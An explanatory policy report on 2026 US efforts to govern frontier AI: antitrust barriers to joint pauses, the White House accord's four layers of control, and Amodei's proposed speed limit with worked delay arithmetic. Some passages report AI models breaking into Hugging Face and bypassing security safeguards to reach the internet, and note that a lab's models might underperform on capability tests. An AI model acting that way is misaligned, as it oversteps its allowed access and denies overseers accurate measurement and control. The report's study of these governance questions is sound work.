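The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It might do the same if a lab advertised its embedded evaluators and then quietly shut them out, which would give voluntary pledges some legal force without a new law. The agency can also require outside reviewers after a company has broken the rules. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook required independent privacy assessments every two years for two decades.

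But the FTC can use this power mostly after a lab has done something wrong. It does not license models, and it would struggle to make a lab admit evaluators before then. The agency's priorities have also changed since Khan left. In July 2026 it was arguing that federal law overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's, so it is unlikely to toughen enforcement for now.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

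The FTC also helps enforce antitrust law, the main legal obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and an agreement among competitors to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause, in which rival labs agree to stop developing and releasing products, looks very much like such an agreement.

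Good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to labs trying to prevent a catastrophe for everyone else, but the labs would first have to risk years of litigation, triple damages, and further suits from customers and state attorneys general.

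The design of the pause matters a great deal:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | A rival can carry on |
| Each lab separately hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses | Moderate | One lab's failed test can still hold back another lab's products |
| The labs sign a joint agreement to pause | High; a court might condemn it automatically | Firm commitments and penalties make the agreement easy to prove |
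| A law orders every lab to stop at set danger thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk is small as long as METR only publishes its findings and each lab decides alone how to respond. If both labs promised to stop training whenever METR told them to, they would be close to the second arrangement in the table. Common safety tests should be easier to defend than a common limit on the pace of development, since the tests don't have to reduce what anyone sells.

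The Justice Department and the FTC could make cooperation legally safer by issuing guidance. They have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests they explain when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits rather than treat it as automatically illegal. But their guidance would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing. A statute requiring labs to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the legal risk, though in June Felstead saw no sign that one was coming.

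He does not want Congress to give the labs a general exemption. Companies legally allowed to agree to release fewer models could use the same meetings to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. Any permission would have to cover only specific safety measures, with conditions strict enough to stop the labs from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

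## The White House accord of September 2026 and voluntary commitments

In 2026 the Trump administration asked the labs for voluntary commitments because it did not want to impose testing or a slower pace on them. In a June executive order, it invited them to show the government their strongest models early. On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay on pacing, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. Neither the order nor the accord lets the government stop a model.

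### The June order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic espionage and code-breaking. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

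The partners would use their head start to protect critical infrastructure, much as the members of Project Glasswing did with Claude Mythos Preview. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, and it sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic alone had decided whom to protect first. But the test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

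The length of the government's access was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft rejected in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that, before that draft, some members of the administration had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The final text rules this out by stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

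Outsiders know little about who has taken part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by 24 June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models and the White House was pressing Meta to join them. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participants, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in mid-October.

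The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Labs that saw this happen to a competitor have good reason to accept the next invitation. If the scheme does work this way, companies face some of the pressure of a licensing system without its usual protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects to relying on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, which a secret test does not give the public.

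### What the six companies promised

The accord's name is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed, but Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not.

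webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the short text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
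3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these teams and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is better than the state laws in one respect. It covers training as well as deployment, and its first layer describes the kind of break-in that OpenAI's models had carried out at Hugging Face. That break-in fell below California's threshold for a reportable incident.

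In the accord, the companies set no deadlines and accepted no penalties. They did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, and nobody outside a company can stop a model. An auditor might, for example, tell a lab's board committee that the lab's monitoring misses half of the work its AI agents do overnight. The committee could give managers three months to fix the problem and let the agents keep running in the meantime. The lab would still be complying with the accord, and the public would not know about the problem. If the committee ignored the warning, the lab would be breaking the accord, but outsiders would find out only through a leak.

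The committee's independence would also vary from company to company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors he disagrees with. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, so a committee there could more easily oppose the executives.

State law could make some of these promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework, so a lab that wrote the four layers into its framework would risk a fine for ignoring them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which would make much of the third layer a legal requirement. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but gives no timetable or criteria for doing so.

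### How each side read it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle AI's growth. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. He also planned to name an "AI czar" within days, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership.

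Amodei was more guarded. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he called the accord only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". Despite using the same phrase, the two disagree about what should follow, since Amodei had already asked Congress for mandatory testing and a power to block models.

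None of the accord's four layers would slow any company down, although several of the companies' leaders had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier. Huamani and Chan (2026) had identified competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The accord avoided all three by including audits instead of a slowdown.

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate, including in safety. That is a good argument against rules that prescribe technical methods, but a weaker one against making the accord compulsory, because a law could require an audit and still let each company design its own controls. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's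 hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the harm.

Anthropic's signature helped Trump and Sacks present self-regulation as sufficient. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and Anthropic would have had no say in those standards if it had refused to sign. Anthropic could also support both the accord and a law, and it soon made clear that it still wanted a law.

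On 16 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that an AI industry with no strong laws to restrain it resembled a racing car with no brakes, out on public roads after dark. AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026) also quotes his complaint that his children's toys face more regulation than the AI he works on.

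The comparison leaves out the state laws and the EU's AI Act, but it is fair about testing. An American toymaker must have an accredited laboratory test a toy before selling it, while no American law yet requires an independent test before an AI company releases a model. Toys are also a precedent for turning a voluntary standard into law. The American toy industry's main safety standard was voluntary until 2008, when Congress made it compulsory, but only after companies had recalled millions of toys, many of them coated in lead paint.

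Clark added that Trump opposed regulation but China did not. If he is right, the fear of losing to an unregulated Chinese industry is a weaker reason for not regulating American labs. China might still refuse to slow down, though, and Amodei's plan needs its agreement. In the week before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead.

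### What followed the signing

Deutscher writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices the accord asked for, and that leading labs' existing controls do not always work, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

OpenAI explicitly linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord. Altman had pledged closer access in September, but the accord gave OpenAI an easier promise to cite. A weak industry-wide agreement can do the same for any company whose own pledge was stronger.

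Anthropic's work with METR and its partnership with Accenture both began before the accord, so the accord didn't cause them. They are evidence that a lab will admit outsiders voluntarily.

The other layers are harder for outsiders to follow. The accord does not require a company to announce that it has formed a board committee, name its members or publish minutes of the industry's meetings. The public might not be able to tell whether a company has done all of the work or none of it.

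### How labs kept earlier promises

Wang and colleagues' scores showed that companies kept their 2023 White House commitments unevenly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies later made the same promise.

About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a finished version within three months and released it about three months late. The record is mixed, but anyone could see which companies were late because the original commitment had a deadline and resulted in published documents.

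The Seoul companies also made the harder promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is difficult to reconcile with this promise, because the company now commits to delay only in certain competitive conditions. But a breach is almost impossible to prove because the Seoul text let each company define its own limits, as Anthropic could point out.

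| Voluntary arrangement | Main promise | Deadline | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, share information | None | Whatever each company publishes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models with intolerable risks | February 2025, for the framework | The framework, but rarely the decisions behind a release |
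| Executive order, June 2026 | Give the government early access | None; access lasts up to 30 days | Very little while the framework is secret |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of control and audit | None | Whatever each company or its auditor publishes |

Most of the accord consists of promises about companies' internal practices. Companies have been worse at keeping promises of this kind than promises to publish something, or at least worse at showing that they kept them.

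### When self-regulation worked: nuclear power

Self-regulation can change how a dangerous industry behaves. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sent experienced engineers to every plant, graded what they found and shared the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where a bad score was embarrassing. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply in the following years, though government regulation had also become stricter after the accident.

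INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, worked even though it kept its grades from the public, so secrecy alone would not make a system like the accord's fail. Other conditions mattered more. The electricity companies believed that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Most of them were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. They all answered to the same inspectors, and their insurer eventually charged companies with poor grades higher premiums.

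INPO's inspectors were also backed by a regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left early in 1988. The inspectors had been right about the plant's problems, but the company made drastic changes only after the government shut it down.

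AI labs share some of the utilities' fear, since one lab's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete fiercely for customers and can gain from a rival's setback. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor, which makes it easier to avoid a demanding one. And if a lab ignored its auditor as Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO, no American agency would have clear legal power to shut the model down on safety grounds. The European Commission could restrict the model, but only in Europe.

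## The November 2026 proposals for legal limits on the pace of AI development

On 30 November 2026, two months after signing the White House accord, Amodei asked Congress for a government power to stop work inside a lab and legal limits on how fast that work can go, neither of which is in the accord. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made related appeals the same day.

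### The five principles

The outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Stanton gives most of its content.

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents involving the model, and gives sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
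3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing the frontier. The law blocks the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match.

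The biggest change since June concerns models that a lab never releases. Under Anthropic's June framework, engineers could have worked with a risky new model for months before it appeared in a report, and no agency could have stopped a training run. The November principles would require an assessment whenever training or internal use begins, and would let the government forbid either. These rules could have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face while still in internal testing.

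At the start of a training run, a lab can describe its security and monitoring but can only predict what the model will be able to do, so a government that blocked the run would be acting on a prediction. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block runs, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own would be worse.

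The outline is also much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. That draft would have required the government to persuade a court that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, while the November test is "an unacceptable risk to the public". The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but Amodei now says a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He adds that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had found the October draft unacceptable, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). These are only principles, however, and the October draft was much weaker than the principles Anthropic based it on.

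### How much a waiting period would slow a lab

The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Labs have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and almost nobody worries about that. At the other extreme, a model might build its own successor with no human involvement or understanding. A law that listed forbidden tasks would soon be out of date. A waiting period avoids this problem by restricting which model may do the work, whatever the task.

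The effect of a waiting period depends on what the lab does while it waits. In a hypothetical example, a lab's researchers already use a model called A. Each successor requires 180 days of research at the speed A allows, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. With no rule, the lab finishes B on day 180. B helps it build C in 120 days, and C helps it build D in 80, so D is ready on day 380. A waiting period would apply twice before D is finished, to B and then to C.

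| Length of each wait | D is ready if research stops during the wait | D is ready if research continues with the older model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 380 | Day 380 |
| 14 days | Day 408 | Day 389 |
| 60 days | Day 500 | Day 420 |
| 90 days | Day 560 | Day 440 |

Under Amodei's rule, the lab's staff could keep doing research during each wait with the previous model, which in this example is two-thirds as fast as the new one. In 90 days they would do what would have taken 60 days with the new model, so the wait would delay D by 30 days, compared with 90 if all research stopped.

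How much the rule slows a lab also depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the model made research only 1.1 times as fast, a 90-day wait would set the lab back about eight days, and if it doubled the speed, 45 days. The rule therefore slows a lab most when its models are improving fastest, which is desirable in a limit on the pace of development.

The wait is meant to prevent a runaway process. Without it, the imaginary lab's first five generations take 180, 120, 80, 53 and 36 days, and the total never exceeds 540 days however many generations follow. Real labs would run short of chips and time for training long before that. Still, a lab that has to wait 60 days before using a model in its research can't have each model build the next within hours.

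Lifland simulated the proposal in much more detail and found that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are consistent with the simple example, in which a waiting period causes only a modest delay.

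A waiting period also would not affect other causes of acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. He argues that the company probably gave its faster researchers more computing power to run experiments, and that after allowing for this, AI's share is below half. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. A model that doubled a lab's effective labour would therefore make research about 1.46 times as fast, close to the figure assumed above. Doubling the computing would make research about 1.37 times as fast, which a waiting period would not prevent.

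### How a lab could get round the rule

Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which gives labs an incentive to split one large advance into several small ones.

Suppose the law counts a model as significantly better if it makes research at least 20% faster. The imaginary lab could replace its single jump from A to B with three updates, each making research about 14.5% faster than the last. Together they would make research 1.5 times as fast, but because none reaches 20%, the lab could use each one the day it was finished and lose no time.

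A better rule would compare a new model with the models the lab had at the start of the waiting period. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) uses such a definition, under which a lab may use only models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. With a 20% allowance added, the second small update would break this rule because it is 31% better than A.

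That still requires a way to measure capability precisely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up had a margin of error too wide to tell whether a lab would be over a legal threshold of 20%. A regulator could use standard tests instead, but labs would have a reason to do badly on them.

A lab could also do forbidden research on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this problem affects nearly any limit on research, including a delay in internal use. He proposes that labs report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. Labeling research by its purpose is another weakness. Anthropic's own waiting period allows safety and security work with the new model, but a faster training method developed for an alignment experiment may be just as useful for the next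 commercial model.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think auditors could keep the error in such reports to about 6%, though only with measures well beyond basic record-keeping. They prefer to limit computing power directly. In their post introducing the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that letting labs use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion in AI progress by a year. That is a much larger effect than Lifland expects from a waiting period. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that limits on resources also seem fairly easy to game, and recommends preparing them together with speed limits and safety standards that a lab must meet before it continues.

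Amodei's fifth principle is a standard of this last kind, and it requires good evidence that safety has kept up. METR's October review suggests that such evidence does not exist yet, because the review's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited abilities.

### What Anthropic is doing without a law

Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic had taken or would take itself, which Parekh says he described as experiments and not permanent commitments.

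| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | At the start of training and of internal use | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Testing and blocking | Compulsory tests; the government can stop a model | Outside tests and reviews, but the reviewers cannot stop a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Compulsory at every frontier lab | METR staff and others, whom Anthropic can send away |
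| Speed limit | 60 to 90 days, which an agency can lengthen | 14 days, which Anthropic can lengthen or drop |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds tied to safety | Next training run postponed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused |

The 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. In the example above, two 14-day waits would delay model D by nine days over more than a year.

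In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations separate Anthropic from an AI it can't stop, the waits would add 84 days. He considers this absurdly little, and even that figure is generous, because he assumes no progress happens during the waits. If research continued with an older model that was two-thirds as fast, the delay would shrink to 28 days.

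Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it could improve its next model's alignment and better protect the weights. It said that no incident had prompted the decision and that it might wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

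Lifland's median estimate is that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. The product may arrive six weeks later, which is expensive for Anthropic, but its researchers keep working during those weeks, and the later training run can use the improvements they find.

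The transfer of staff may matter more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leaders. That shifts people from making models more powerful to the work that a slowdown is supposed to leave time for. Outsiders can't easily tell how long they will stay in those roles.

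### Is one careless company enough?

Amodei wants a law mainly because, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Suppose five labs each independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is 9.6%. If four labs cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth changed nothing, the total would fall to 2.8%, with most of it coming from the fifth lab. A law that made the fifth lab as careful as the others would reduce the total to about 1%.

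So once the other labs have become careful, one careless lab can account for most of the remaining danger, and further caution by the others can't make up for it. This is a good argument for a law, but it doesn't justify any lab delaying precautions until one passes, since the four labs in this example removed most of the original risk voluntarily.

Häggström objects on moral grounds that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. His objection is part of a debate among people worried about AI over whether labs should stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping, and Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin replied to him. Since February, Anthropic has answered that a lab that stops alone mostly changes who is in the lead. That is a reasonable argument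 against a long pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of, say, 30.

An act of Congress also couldn't make a lab in China comply, although Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind said

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own memo later the same day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", VandeHei and Allen report. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to access the internet.

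OpenAI's thresholds resemble Amodei's fifth principle, but its memo focuses on how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly it gets there. A waiting period with no limit on capability would eventually allow a superintelligence of any strength. A limit on capability would let labs race up to it, and someone would have to decide how to compare a model that can prove famous theorems with a human who can't but has better everyday judgement. Altman and Brockman expect the limits to change over time, so whoever could raise them would have enormous power. In June, OpenAI had opposed giving the government authority over releases.

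Demis Hassabis said less, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Almost everyone can accept that principle, and it doesn't require labs to do anything in particular. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini model's abilities to self-improvement, the practice that Amodei wants to slow down.

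### The objections, and the answer on China

Within hours, David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Terry, writing in *National Review*, described the essay as another request for Washington to impose Amodei's "own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. This is accurate, but the criticism would be stronger if Anthropic were asking to be exempt.

Critics who want more caution object to Amodei's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

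Amodei wants to slow AI development in China as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, and crack down on distillation. He also wants labs to protect their model weights and research secrets. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, called MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

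Security matters even more under a legal limit on the pace of AI development, because a thief who copied a new model's weights on the day the lab finished it could use the model for research immediately, while the lab had to wait.

According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the worked example, two 90-day waits would use up two months of that lead if research continued, which is tolerable, or six months if it stopped, which could be the whole lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in months matters less than America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one. As AI takes over more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down and later speed up faster than China.

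Parrack himself considers what would happen if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Both are serious possibilities, and Moonshot came close to the American frontier despite the disadvantage. His argument supports a modest waiting period better than a slowdown lasting years.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said in November that AI would be a top priority and promised comprehensive legislation. Individual senators want quite different things, as Mills (2026) reports in *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting*. Mark Kelly of Arizona called for safeguards and independent examiners inside AI companies, which is close to Amodei's third principle. Bernie Sanders, an independent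 who sits with the Democrats, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year.

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Ted Cruz, who has been negotiating the Senate's bill on blocking unsafe models, will lose his committee chairmanship to a Democrat. Both proposals mainly concern audits, incident reports and dangerous releases. Someone would still have to draft a waiting period and define "significantly greater capabilities" in a way that a lab could not easily get around.

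Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress enacted. An override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so many Republicans would have to support it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may work with Democrats on AI safety.

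An override is possible. On 1 January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which he had rejected partly because it did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. Members of both parties were unwilling to lose the defence bill over a dispute about technology. Supporters of AI rules could try to attach them to the same kind of bill, as Republicans tried with preemption in 2025.

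If a veto stood, no American law would limit the pace of AI development unless California acted on its administration's recommendation to let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could end its 14-day wait at any time. But the new committee chairs could, without the president's signature, demand documents and testimony from the labs, including evidence of how the labs use unreleased models in their own research.
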